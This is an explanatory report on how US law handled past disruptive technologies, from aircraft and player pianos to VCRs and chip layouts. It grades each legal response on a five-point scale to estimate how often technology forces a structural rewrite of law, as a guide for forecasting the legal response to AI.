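# How often legal systems absorb disruptive technologies without a structural rewrite, and what that implies for AI

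## What would it mean for a new technology to overturn existing law?

Lawyers have argued over how to handle nearly every major technology since the railway, and each time somebody has complained that existing law is inadequate. People said it of the aircraft, the computer and the internet, and they now say it of artificial intelligence (AI). Sometimes judges applied the old rules with little fuss. Sometimes a legislature patched a statute or set up an agency, and sometimes it abandoned the old rule. How often each of these happened matters for forecasting whether AI will force a wholesale rewriting of the law. Most of the cases are American, because the American record is the best documented.

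Writers often describe law as losing a race with technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) found this metaphor applied to railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet by writers who made little effort to explain why it fit. It is also hard to test. Counting how often technology has overturned the law requires a definition of overturning, and that requires some legal background.

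### Where rules come from and how they stretch

Legislatures, courts and agencies make law in the United States. Congress and the state legislatures pass statutes. Courts decide disputes, and a higher court's reasons in one case become precedent, which binds the courts below it in later cases of the same kind. Much of the law of property, contract and accidents is common law, meaning that it developed through such decisions rather than statutes. Agencies issue detailed regulations under powers that statutes grant them. The Constitution overrides all of these, and courts can enforce it even against Congress. The rules and tests that courts apply in a given field, such as negligence, are called that field's doctrine.

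Judges apply precedent to new facts by analogy. They ask which features of the earlier case mattered to its outcome and whether the new case shares them. In 2001 a Massachusetts court decided that a name typed at the end of an email was a signature, because earlier courts had accepted a name typed at the end of a telegram and the email seemed equivalent. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives this as an example of how little trouble most new technology causes.

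Courts do not always extend existing law to a new technology. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes a 1916 federal case from Montana about whether a statute that let the government seize wagons carrying liquor into prohibited areas also covered a car. If the statute's purpose was to punish people for bringing in liquor, it plausibly did, but the court read "wagon" more narrowly and held that it did not. Crootof and Ard advise looking for the characteristics that matter under the particular law. For example, the fact that wagons and cars both have four wheels may matter under a statute about axles but not under a speed limit.

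How far a rule can extend to new technology also depends on how specifically it is written. A broad standard, such as "drivers must take reasonable care," sets a goal and leaves a court to decide afterwards what the goal required. A specific rule, such as "no driver may exceed 30 miles an hour," lets drivers know in advance whether they are breaking it. Bennett Moses uses brakes as an example. A law requiring anti-lock brakes in every new car is clear but becomes useless once somebody invents a better brake. A law requiring every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all brakes alike, but would still fail a car that, instead of stopping, bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law commanding everyone to act so as to preserve human life would never become obsolete, but it would give manufacturers no guidance.

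### What goes wrong, and what lawyers do about it

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow new technology into four types. One is a call for special laws to ban, restrict or encourage a new activity. For example, railways killed workers and concentrated economic power, so people wanted rules made for railways.

A new technology can also leave the law so uncertain that nobody can tell people in advance how it applies to them. This happened when a Tennessee couple divorced and fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the mother. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's Supreme Court then decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the former spouses' interests against each other.

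A clear rule may also cover too much or too little for its purpose. Courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so a company could only bring to court a printout made for the trial. Many courts changed the rule to admit these printouts.

The last problem is obsolescence, where the reason for a rule no longer applies. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that the child of a wife living with her husband was legitimate, unless he was impotent. That made sense when there were few other ways to show that he wasn't the father. Blood tests later provided one, and in 1980 the state changed the rule to allow them.

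Rules can fit badly even when technology has not changed, but Bennett Moses argues that drafters could not have avoided the problems new technology causes. Someone who writes "no vehicles in the park" can think of bicycles and roller skates and define "vehicle" accordingly, whereas nobody drafting a law in 1872 could have allowed for paternity tests. Bennett Moses also thinks lawyers exaggerate how often such problems arise, and calls them "relatively rare and quite specific". When cars acquired electric windows, for example, nobody asked whether the traffic rules still applied. Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

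Crootof and Ard start from the uncertainty that a technology can create about whether and how a law applies, whether the law still serves its purpose, or which institution should decide. They describe three responses: lawyers and judges can extend existing law by analogy, lawmakers can create new law, or legal actors can reassess the whole regime, which often leads to a new institution or a shift of power between existing ones. They write that legal actors "overwhelmingly favor the first". Extending a rule takes little effort and keeps to familiar categories, and people who disagree about the rule's purpose can still agree on the result.

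That is probably right as a description of legal habits, but Crootof and Ard base it on another scholar's judgement, not a count. A rule can also stay in force without working. They give the example of two naval treaties, from 1930 and 1936, which required submarines, like surface warships, to make sure a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. Submarines have no room for passengers, and states widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War. It technically still binds the parties.

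### A scale of five grades

Crootof and Ard's categories describe what a lawyer might choose to do. They are too broad for grading what happened to a rule. "Extending existing law" covers both a judge who applies a rule as it stands and one who quietly alters it, and "creating new law" covers both a one-line exception and a new federal agency. Splitting each category in two and adding a top grade for cases where the old rule stopped governing gives a scale from 0 to 4. The table applies this scale to an imaginary electric delivery cart in the park where vehicles are banned, with the city council as the legislature.

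| Grade | What happened to the rule | The cart in the park |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Applied | Courts used the existing rule without changing it | A judge finds that the cart is a vehicle and fines its owner |
| 1, Reinterpreted | Courts changed the rule, with no new statute | A judge decides that "vehicle" now means something that carries people, and the cart may enter |
| 2, Amended | The legislature added an exception, duty or licence inside the existing body of law | The council adds a line to the ban exempting carts that go no faster than a walker |
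| 3, Supplemented | The legislature added a dedicated statute or agency while the old rules continued to apply | The council passes a cart ordinance and opens a licensing office, and the ban on vehicles stands |
| 4, Replaced | The old rule stopped governing the matter and another took its place | The council repeals the ban and sets a noise limit for everything in the park |

Bennett Moses's four problems do not correspond to the grades, because the problems explain why somebody wanted a change and the grades record what happened. A complaint that a rule is obsolete can end at grade 0 if the courts disagree. The scale also doesn't measure whether the outcome was good. Submarines and the duty to passengers, for example, would score a 0 or close to it.

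Most of the argument is over grade 3. It is fair to say that the creation of a federal agency shows a technology overturned the law, since people now answer to an authority and rules that did not exist before, but it is also fair to reply that the ordinary law of contract and negligence carried on underneath. So "structural rewrite" has two definitions. The strict one covers only grade 4, and the broad one covers grades 3 and 4. Any outcome that doesn't meet the definition in use is absorption.

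Two conventions settle some of the awkward cases. Where courts and a legislature both acted on the same rule, the higher grade counts. The grade depends on what happened to the rule, regardless of the statute's length, because even a long act may only add an exception to that rule.

### From grades to base rates

Assigning grades lets us count outcomes. A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome, and the reference class is the set of cases used to calculate it.

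In an invented set of twenty graded cases, fourteen fall in grades 0 to 2, four in grade 3 and two in grade 4. The base rate of structural rewrite is 10% on the strict definition, which counts only grade 4, and 30% on the broad one, which also counts grade 3. In five of the twenty cases the technology could kill bystanders, and three of those five ended in grade 3 or 4. For a new and dangerous machine, this narrower class looks like the better guide, and its rate on the broad definition is 60%. But with only five cases, moving one between grades 2 and 3 would change that rate by twenty percentage points.

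Forecasters call starting from such a share the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the particulars of the case, such as who is lobbying, which doctrine is in trouble, and what the technology can do. Most commentary on law and technology takes the inside view, even though it is nearly always possible to find a plausible reason why this case is different. The outside view can miss the occasional case that really is different. The common advice is to start with the base rate, adjust it for the particulars, and be suspicious of very large adjustments.

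The result depends on which technologies are counted. If every invention were included, absorption would look far more common than rewriting, since electric windows and can openers all score 0. Rewriting would look more common if the sample held only technologies famous for changing the law. This report therefore includes a technology only if someone at the time is on record saying that existing law could not cope with it. This test selects cases by the alarm they caused and leaves the outcome open. It also avoids having to decide which technologies are truly exceptional, a question Crootof and Ard think lawyers should stop asking, since any technology can unsettle the law as its uses change.

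The test has its own biases. People who want a new statute have good reason to call the present law hopeless, so complaints will tend to cluster where a campaign for legislation was already under way, which raises the share of rewrites in the sample. Complaints that came to nothing may also be harder to find a century later, which would raise the share further, although writers on technology like to retell false alarms as cautionary tales, which lowers it. Because AI is already causing loud alarm, a sample of technologies that also caused alarm is at least roughly the right comparison.

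### Aircraft and the landowner

A single grade for each technology would not work, because one technology can raise problems in several separate bodies of law. Aircraft, for example, raised them in at least two.

The common law of property had adopted a Latin maxim, *cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum*, meaning that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the sky. For centuries it came up mainly when a building or a tree overhung a neighbour's land. After the first hot-air balloon flight in 1783, it implied that every balloonist was a trespasser. Yet apparently nobody ever sued a balloonist merely for passing over, according to Huebert's (2010) review of Stuart Banner's history *Who Owns the Sky?* in a journal of free-market economics.

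Airlines could not count on the same indulgence. *Aviation, 1903-1948* (DRE, 2022), an essay on a legal history blog, explains that no airline could bargain with every landowner along a route, so pilots faced "continual litigation in trespass" if courts applied the maxim literally. Giving airlines the power to buy rights of way compulsorily would not have helped much, because the weather kept forcing pilots off their planned routes. *Aerial Navigation in the Law of Trespass*, a 1919 law review note, began by predicting that aviation would lead the law of trespass to "undoubtedly be greatly modified". This prediction alone falls slightly short of the inclusion test, since it forecasts a change without quite saying that the old rule had failed, but together with the fear of endless lawsuits it is enough to meet the test.

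The change came through a model statute, a court ruling and an act of Congress. In 1922 the American Bar Association approved a model state statute that made flight over other people's land lawful unless the aircraft flew low enough to interfere with the owner's existing use of the land or the space above it. Legislators worried that this took something from landowners and that the government would have to pay for it. Huebert explains that the solution was to declare that the right of flight had always existed. In 1923 a Minnesota trial judge reached the same result without a statute, reasoning that the maxim came from an age when nobody thought the upper air could be put to practical use. In 1926 Congress declared a public right to fly through the "navigable airspace", meaning the air above whatever minimum safe altitude regulators set.

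The case lawyers remember came twenty years later. Thomas Causby's family kept chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport at Greensboro, North Carolina. Military aircraft began using the airport in 1942, and the approach to one runway crossed the property at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house. The noise and lights kept the family awake, about 150 chickens died flying into the walls in fright, and the business closed. The Causbys argued that the government had in effect taken their property and owed them compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

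In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the maxim in a few lines. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. But the Court agreed with the Causbys that flights so low and so frequent that they directly interfered with the use of the land were a taking. Douglas reasoned that a landowner must still control the "immediate reaches" of the air, or nobody could put up a building or plant a tree, and that he owns at least as much of it as he can occupy or use. The public right of flight did not cover the bombers, which flew far below the minimum altitudes for airlines of 500 feet by day and 1,000 by night. The Court declined to say exactly where the owner's air stopped, and it sent the case back for findings on whether the government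 had taken a permanent right or a temporary one.

Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the noise and glare might justify an ordinary suit for damages but were not a taking of property. His larger objection was that Congress should decide how to handle such problems. He argued that courts "do not possess the techniques or the personnel" to do so, that Congress did, and that the majority had restricted Congress by turning the landowner's claim into a constitutional right.

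The pair of aircraft and landowners' rights is graded 2, Amended. The courts' work alone would make it a 1, but state legislatures and Congress had also written the right of flight into statute as an exception to the landowner's rights. The choice between 1 and 2 is close, but it doesn't affect the larger question, since both count as absorption on either definition. Huebert calls *Causby* the "ultimate demise" of the maxim and says that landowners now have no right to the sky above them, which would make it a 4. That overstates the change, because the Causbys won on the ground that they owned the air just over their roof. The old rule still covers the air that people had actually used, though no longer the air higher up.

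The Court did not draw that line, and drones have made this a problem again. They fly between the treetops and the navigable airspace, and Crootof and Ard report that courts have yet to settle how high a landowner's rights against drones extend.

### Aircraft and the control of the airspace

Trespass is a separate matter from who may fly, in what machine and under whose traffic rules. For those questions, the obvious analogy was the sea. In *Liability for Accidents in Aerial Navigation*, the jurist Simeon Baldwin (1910) was already asking whether there was a right to navigate the air like the right to navigate the sea. Meanwhile, states were adopting different rules on pilots' licences and aircraft registration, and the industry wanted one set of rules.

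This pair easily passes the inclusion test. The American Bar Association's aviation committee believed that Congress had no constitutional power to regulate flying nationwide and wanted an amendment, which is a very strong claim that existing law could not cope. According to the Coolidge Review's *When Aviation Took Off*, President Calvin Coolidge told Congress in December 1923 that "laws should be passed regulating aviation", though he gave no details. His Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, had been lobbying for a federal bureau since 1922. Hoover liked to call aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation, which the Coolidge Foundation describes as not quite accurate. The official history of the FAA, the present-day federal regulator, includes the view that aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action, but a retrospective account like this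 would not satisfy the test on its own.

Congress decided that it had the power, and no amendment followed. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and make air traffic rules. It declared complete national sovereignty over the country's airspace, to the exclusion of foreign nations. Flying without the right certificate, or against the traffic rules, carried a civil penalty of $500. Hoover's department set up an Aeronautics Branch under William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped draft the act. He argued that officials needed the wide discretion it gave them if regulations were to "keep pace with the development of this new art".

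This was arguably a replacement. Section 7 of the act provided that the navigation and shipping laws of the United States, including their rules on collisions, "shall not be construed to apply" to aircraft. Congress thus excluded aircraft from the nearest existing body of law and created a new one specifically for them.

On a closer reading, grade 3 fits better. Nothing in the act suggests that shipping law already governed aircraft in any settled way. Congress was blocking an analogy before courts could rely on it. The same section let officials issue regulations applying existing customs, public health and immigration laws to aircraft, along with the rules on the entry and clearance of ships. Suits to collect the penalties were to follow admiralty procedure as nearly as possible. States could still reserve airspace where this did not conflict with federal reservations or airways. The act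 set no rule on who pays when an aircraft falls on a house, which left that question to the ordinary law of accidents. This pair is therefore Supplemented, which counts as absorption on the strict definition and as a structural rewrite on the broad one.

Later events strengthened the new layer without changing the grade. According to DRE, civil aviation had no single federal agency until 1938, when Congress also gave a board power over airline routes and fares. No government body had regulated passenger fares before then. Congress removed much of that economic control in 1978. The core of the 1926 settlement has lasted much longer. Under the U.S. Code's *Sovereignty and use of airspace* (2016), the federal government still has exclusive sovereignty over the airspace, and citizens have a public right of transit through it.

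Aircraft received a grade of 2 under one rule and 3 under another. Giving aircraft a single grade would mean choosing between the chicken farm case and the Aeronautics Branch, and on the broad definition that choice would decide whether aviation counted as a structural rewrite. The unit of counting is therefore the technology–rule pair, one technology meeting one legal rule.

Someone could inflate the total by pairing aviation separately with customs, immigration, insurance and a dozen other rules, most of which barely changed, and counting a dozen more absorptions. Requiring a recorded complaint for each pair, not just each technology, limits this but doesn't rule it out. Two pairs from the same technology also aren't independent evidence. The same industry pressed for both changes in the law of the air, and Congress contributed to both in a single act.

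## How did copyright law respond to machines that copy and transmit?

Copyright gives an author control over a list of acts, such as copying a work or performing it in public, for a limited time. Acts not on the list, such as reading a book or humming a tune in private, need no permission. Judges developed trespass law case by case, but in the United States the list of an author's rights comes entirely from Congress, and courts have been reluctant to add to it. Each new machine therefore raised the question of whether what it did was one of the acts listed in the statute.

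### Player pianos

A player piano plays music from a roll of perforated paper. As the roll moves, its holes let air into the mechanism, which sounds the notes. By 1902 Americans had at least 70,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made over a million rolls that year.

The bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, predicted that such machines would end amateur playing and singing. His legal complaint was that composers were "entirely unprotected by the copyright laws" and earned nothing from the rolls. This wasn't quite true, since one roll company had paid a songwriter as early as 1882, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018). A later study, *John Philip Sousa and 'The Menace of Mechanical Music'*, describes the article as part of a larger scheme to win public support for a new copyright statute. President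 Theodore Roosevelt had also called for change, telling Congress in December 1905 that the copyright laws needed a complete revision and that perfecting them by further amendment "seems impracticable". Sousa heard opponents argue that Congress could do nothing for composers without a constitutional amendment, much as aviation lawyers would later argue about flying.

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that player-piano rolls were not "copies" of sheet music. A music publisher had sued a company that sold rolls of two of its songs. Justice William Day defined a copy of music as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Even people who made rolls couldn't read them, so he classed them as parts of a machine. He added that lower courts had all ruled this way since 1888, and that Congress had amended the law several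 times since then without objecting. Day conceded that manufacturers might be using music they had not paid for, but thought this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed reluctantly, because he thought the result gave copyright less scope than its purpose required.

*The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909) explains that the House Committee on Patents at first meant to add mechanical reproduction to the list of exclusive rights. The committee changed its mind because of the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of piano rolls. Aeolian had signed contracts with more than 80 music publishers that would take effect if the law recognised such a right, and it was paying for the *White-Smith* litigation in the hope that a court would recognise one. A new exclusive right would have given Aeolian control of much of the country's popular music, and the committee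 feared a "mechanical-music trust".

In 1906, a lawyer for rival piano makers had suggested that his clients did not mind paying composers, provided that every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. A study in *Copyright Law Revision* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1960) traces this idea through a dozen or so bills. After hearings in March 1908, the chairman of the Senate's patents committee told the industries to try to agree on a text. Songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies all accepted a universal royalty, although the phonograph companies thought two cents was too much for a cheap record.

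Congress responded in March 1909, just over a year after the Court's ruling, with a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work without the owner's permission for a set fee. Under the 1909 Copyright Act, a composer could refuse to allow any mechanical reproduction of a piece. Once he allowed one, anyone else could make a roll or record of the same piece by paying him two cents.

This pair, player pianos and the right to copy music, is graded 2, Amended. Although the 1909 act was the complete revision that Roosevelt had asked for, the committee deliberately kept the old wording of the basic rights, some of which dated from 1790, and added the new right and its licence alongside. It also kept the Court's definition of a copy. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's study, Congress changed the result of *White-Smith* but not its rationale. As a result, some courts later used the piano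 roll case as a precedent for denying copyright to computer programs stored in chips, since nobody was meant to read those either, as David Friedman recounts in *Does technology require new law?* The licence is still in force, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Royalty rates* (2026), a record company now owes 13.1 cents for each song on each disc or download, or more if the song is long.

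### Photocopiers and fair use

The 1909 act was still in force when photocopiers became common in offices and libraries. According to Time's *Copying v. Copyright*, no court had ruled on whether photocopying broke the law until Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the federal government. Two government medical libraries were copying its articles for researchers on request. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States*, the libraries didn't check why anyone wanted a copy, and researchers could keep the copies permanently. A law review note of the time, *Extensive Photoduplication of Copyrighted Scientific Journals by Libraries*, called the new equipment a growing threat to the balance copyright was meant to strike.

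Photocopying an article plainly makes a copy, so the government could not use the piano roll defence. It relied on fair use, a doctrine that judges had developed because the statute, read literally, would have forbidden a reviewer to quote a sentence. When Congress finally wrote the doctrine into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976, it listed four factors for a court to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
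- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

A court considers the four factors together to decide whether a particular use was fair. No factor is decisive, and the statute does not assign weights. Copying a news broadcast may be easier to justify than copying a film, and copying for profit is harder to justify than copying for one's own education. Congress said it meant to restate the judges' doctrine without changing it, so the factors are also a reasonable guide to cases from before 1976.

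An official of the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, first ruled that the libraries owed a royalty. On November 27, 1973, the full court disagreed by four votes to three. The Association of College & Research Libraries reported that the key factor was that the publisher had failed to show that photocopying had hurt its journals financially. The majority regarded its decision as a stopgap and asked Congress for a proper solution. That, together with the age of the statute, is enough for the case to meet the inclusion test.

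Judge Philip Nichols thought the majority had conceded far too much to the libraries. In a passage that The Laboratorium's *Which Would Mean the Libraries Are the Slaveholders?* (2011) reprints, he complained that the libraries benefited enormously from the journals and paid for two subscriptions. However carefully the majority hedged, he wrote, people would conclude that a copyright holder had no rights a library must respect. "We are making the Dred Scott decision of copyright law," he wrote, referring to the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. The comparison was grotesque, but Nichols had a point about how people would read the case. Years later, an official asked the U.S. Department of Justice to settle a disagreement within the government over whether the photocopying decision allowed agencies to copy virtually anything. The department answered that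 no such blanket rule existed.

The Supreme Court divided equally on the case on February 25, 1975. The tie left the lower court's decision standing but set no precedent, so the law on photocopying was hardly clearer than before. Congress supplied a rule the next year, in section 108 of the 1976 act. It allows a library open to the public or to outside researchers to make a single copy of an article for a reader's private study, so long as the library isn't seeking a commercial advantage. It excludes "systematic" copying, and libraries may not use exchanges with each other to replace subscriptions. Guidelines drawn up alongside the act suggested a limit of five copies a year from the recent issues of any one journal.

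The grade is 2 again, because section 108 is an exception inside the Copyright Act. Congress enacted the section three years after the Court of Claims decision.

Section 108 did little for companies with their own research departments. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court considered the case of a Texaco chemist who had photocopied eight articles from a catalysis journal for his files. By then publishers could easily sell permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit that opened in 1978 and collected photocopying fees for thousands of journals. The court counted the lost fees as harm to the market, the fourth factor in fair use, and ruled two to one that the copying was not fair. The dissenting judge objected that this was circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the user needed permission. The majority acknowledged this danger but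 thought it could avoid it by counting only markets that already existed or were likely to develop. Publishers and AI companies are now having much the same argument about training data.

So the doctrine kept changing after Congress acted. Williams & Wilkins lost largely because it could not prove harm, and the clearinghouse made harm much easier to prove. Businesses began to buy blanket licences, which closely resemble compulsory licences, except that the publishers set the price.

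### Cable television

Early cable companies put a tall antenna on a hill and ran wires to homes that could not get a decent picture. They paid the owners of the programmes nothing. United Artists, which owned films that television stations were showing, sued Fortnightly, a cable company that served two towns in West Virginia. The question under the 1909 Copyright Act was whether Fortnightly was "performing" the films.

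In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a cable company did not "perform" the programmes it carried, and so did not infringe copyright. The majority reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not, and it classed cable companies with viewers because their equipment did roughly what a household's rooftop aerial does. The government had urged the Court to devise a compromise, but the justices said that was a job for Congress. Justice Abe Fortas, in dissent, gave the clearest statement that existing law could not cope. He wrote that applying a 1909 statute to cable television called for "the dexterity of Houdini" and not the judgement of Solomon. In *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1974), the Court extended the result to companies that brought in signals from distant cities, which no rooftop aerial could have picked up.

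Congress had meanwhile been trying to replace the 1909 act. According to a legislative history on Justia, the House passed a revision bill in April 1967 by 379 votes to 29, but the bill then stalled, mainly because of cable. In 1971, as a step towards a settlement, the cable companies agreed to support copyright legislation in a deal under which federal regulators relaxed their limits on importing distant signals. The 1976 act then overturned both rulings by defining performance to include retransmission, and section 111 gave cable companies a compulsory licence. They pay a fee based on their receipts and the number of distant signals they carry, and the programme owners share the money.

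The 1976 act came eight years after *Fortnightly* and two after *Teleprompter*. The pair gets a 2, since Congress added an activity to the list and attached a licence to it. The act also created a small agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, to adjust and divide the fees, which arguably makes it a 3. But the tribunal handled several licences within the act and had no wider authority over cable companies. It didn't end the dispute either. When it began adjusting the rates, the industry went back to Congress, and Digital Law Online's *Copyright Law and Practice* notes that a cable reform bill passed the House in September 1982 but failed in the Senate.

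### Video recorders

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in November 1975, and Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued the following year. They sought damages from Sony and an injunction against the machine, but nothing from the people who taped their programmes. The courts therefore had to decide whether taping television at home infringed copyright and, if so, whether Sony was liable for it. The Copyright Act did not address the second question. Judges had held people liable for helping others to infringe, but only when the helper had some continuing involvement, as with a dance hall that hired the band.

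Sony won at trial in 1979. In October 1981 an appeals court reversed the decision on the ground that home taping was not a "productive" use, and suggested that a continuing royalty might be the best remedy. A Congressional Research Service briefing (1985) reports that within days members of Congress had introduced two bills to exempt home taping, and that in December a senator proposed adding a levy that makers of recorders and blank tape would pay to copyright owners. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, supported a similar House bill.

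Valenti's testimony to a House subcommittee on April 12, 1982 is famous for the claim that the video recorder was to the film producer and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) explains that he was arguing for the levy, and the bill he supported would have made home taping expressly lawful. Seth Schoen, who publicised the transcript online in *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*, wrongly described it as an argument for making the machine illegal. Valenti did predict disaster if Congress left things as they were, telling the subcommittee, in the extract on Terra Media, that investment in quality programmes would "surely decline". This pair easily meets the inclusion test.

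Electronics companies and retailers fought the levy through the Home Recording Rights Coalition. An economist told the subcommittee that collecting and distributing the money would require a costly new regulatory programme. An advertising executive testified that most viewers wouldn't bother to cut out the commercials, so his industry would keep paying for free television. Legislators and lobbyists on both sides expected some law to pass in that Congress, but none did.

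Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case, but the term ended without a decision and the Court ordered a second round of argument. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), it ruled 5–4 for Sony.

Justice John Paul Stevens found no copyright precedent for holding a manufacturer liable just because it knew that some customers would infringe, so he borrowed a rule from patent law. Under the patent statute, selling an ordinary article of commerce that has a substantial lawful use is not contributory infringement, even if some buyers use it to infringe. Otherwise, a patent owner could control the sale of products the patent doesn't cover. Stevens applied the same reasoning to copying machines, holding that selling one is lawful if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He declined to say how much lawful use would be substantial, because he thought one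 use of the Betamax, time-shifting, was enough on any view. Time-shifting meant recording a programme to watch it once later and then erase it.

Some time-shifting was lawful because the copyright owners didn't object to it. Officials from the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection to home taping. So did Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. He thought taping helped parents to show it at a sensible hour. A Los Angeles public station's published guide authorised at least some taping of 58% of its programmes. Universal and Disney together accounted for well under 10% of television programming, and Stevens would not let them block a machine that other owners might welcome.

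Stevens then held that time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner objected, because it was private and noncommercial. Copying whole programmes would normally count against viewers, but the broadcaster had invited them to watch the whole programme free. Since the use was noncommercial, Stevens required the studios to show that some harm to the market was likely, and they could not. Both sides had surveyed several hundred owners of the machine in 1978. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used it for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's, 81.9% watched as much ordinary television as before or more. The studios admitted that they had suffered no actual harm, and one of their executives called audience measurement, on which most of their predictions depended, a "black art".

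But both surveys also found that a substantial number of owners were building up libraries of tapes, which is harder to defend than watching a programme once. The trial covered only free broadcasts, so the Court did not rule on taping pay television or swapping tapes with friends. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, did not think ordinary time-shifting was fair use. He would have sent the case back for findings on how much of people's actual recording was lawful. Stevens's test requires only that a machine could be used lawfully, which is far easier for a manufacturer to prove.

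Stevens ended by inviting Congress to take a fresh look, and it mostly declined. New bills in 1983 would have had the two industries negotiate a royalty, with binding arbitration if they failed to agree, but these failed too. The only part of the package to become law was a ban on renting out records without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986) reported that Valenti had returned to the Senate that year to ask for a circuit, at less than 15 cents a machine, that would stop people copying one cassette to another. Congress required something similar in 1998, but the requirement mainly protected prerecorded tapes and pay television and did not restrict the taping of free broadcasts. By 1990 over 60% of American homes with a television had a video recorder, and the studios were making a great deal of money from cassette sales and rentals.

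The pairing of video recorders with copyright liability is graded 1 (Reinterpreted) because Stevens took his test for sellers of copying machines from another statute, and it was new to copyright. If he had only applied the copyright statute as it stood, as he wrote, the grade would be 0.

### Digital audio tape

Copies of ordinary cassettes lose quality with each generation. Digital audio tape, which reached the market in Japan in 1987, let people make copies of copies without that loss. Record companies had been telling Congress since 1982 that the law provided no payment for home taping. It was also unclear whether taping music at home was legal, because the *Sony* decision had dealt only with television. In 1990 a group of songwriters and music publishers sued Sony over its digital recorders.

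No court ever ruled on the question. The parties settled in 1991 and joined the record companies and other manufacturers in asking Congress to enact a compromise. After a House subcommittee hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), the bill became law in October 1992. The act protects consumers from copyright suits for noncommercial home taping of music. In return, manufacturers and importers pay a levy of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank media, which goes to record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers. Every recorder must also contain a circuit that allows copies of an original but blocks copies of those copies. Apart from the circuit, the act is close to what Valenti had wanted for video ten years earlier.

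The act gets a 3, Supplemented, because it works as a dedicated statute alongside ordinary copyright. A manufacturer owes the levy and must fit the circuit whether or not any of its customers infringes a copyright, and the act has its own remedies for companies that disobey. There is some case for a 2, since the act added an exception and a duty to the federal copyright code. This is the least secure of these six grades, and it affects the count under the broad definition.

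The act soon had little to govern because digital tape never caught on with the public and people began to copy music on computers, which the act's definition of a recorder excluded.

### Chip layouts

A microchip is built up in layers, and manufacturers used stencils called masks to print the circuit on each one. Designing the layout could take years, but in the 1970s a competitor could photograph a chip layer by layer and reproduce it for a small fraction of the cost. Copyright doesn't protect the functional shape of a useful object, so the Copyright Office would not register chip layouts. Most layouts didn't qualify for patents either, because they were skilled but routine work rather than inventions. Chip companies complained to Congress, which held its first hearing on the problem in 1979.

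Some early bills would have extended copyright to chip layouts. Publishers objected that this would blur copyright's rule about useful objects, so the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a separate right instead. It protects a layout for ten years, much less than a copyright lasts, and the owner must register the layout within two years of first selling the chip. Competitors may take a chip apart to study it and use what they learn in their own original layouts. Friedman lists the act among the new rules that Congress wrote to fit new technology, rather than among old rules that were stretched to cover it.

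The case of the chip and copyright's exclusion of useful objects clearly scores a 3, because Congress added a dedicated statute for chips and left the exclusion intact. Congress handled the program stored inside the chip differently, amending the copyright code to cover software explicitly. A chip could therefore be protected by a special regime while containing a program protected by ordinary copyright.

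Few lawsuits have been brought under the chip act. The owner of the layout won the best-known case, *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992), but only a handful of reported decisions have followed. The act may have deterred copying, but a likelier reason for the scarcity of lawsuits is that chips became denser and more dependent on each factory's own process, so photographing a rival's chip was no longer a cheap way to make one.

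### Lawsuit, ruling, bargain, statute

In *Sony*, Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had repeatedly "fashioned the new rules that new technology made necessary". He had a reason to stress this, since he was explaining why the Court should not make such a rule itself, but player pianos and cable television fit his description well. In both cases, copyright owners sued and lost because the old statute did not cover the machine. The industries then negotiated, and Congress enacted the result as a narrow licence. Library photocopying went roughly the same way, although the later rules for business copying came from a court and a clearinghouse.

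The other three cases depart from this sequence. Congress acted on chips before any court had decided the question. The two sides in the digital tape dispute struck a bargain before a ruling, when neither could be sure of winning. Video recorders led to a lawsuit and a ruling, but no bargain.

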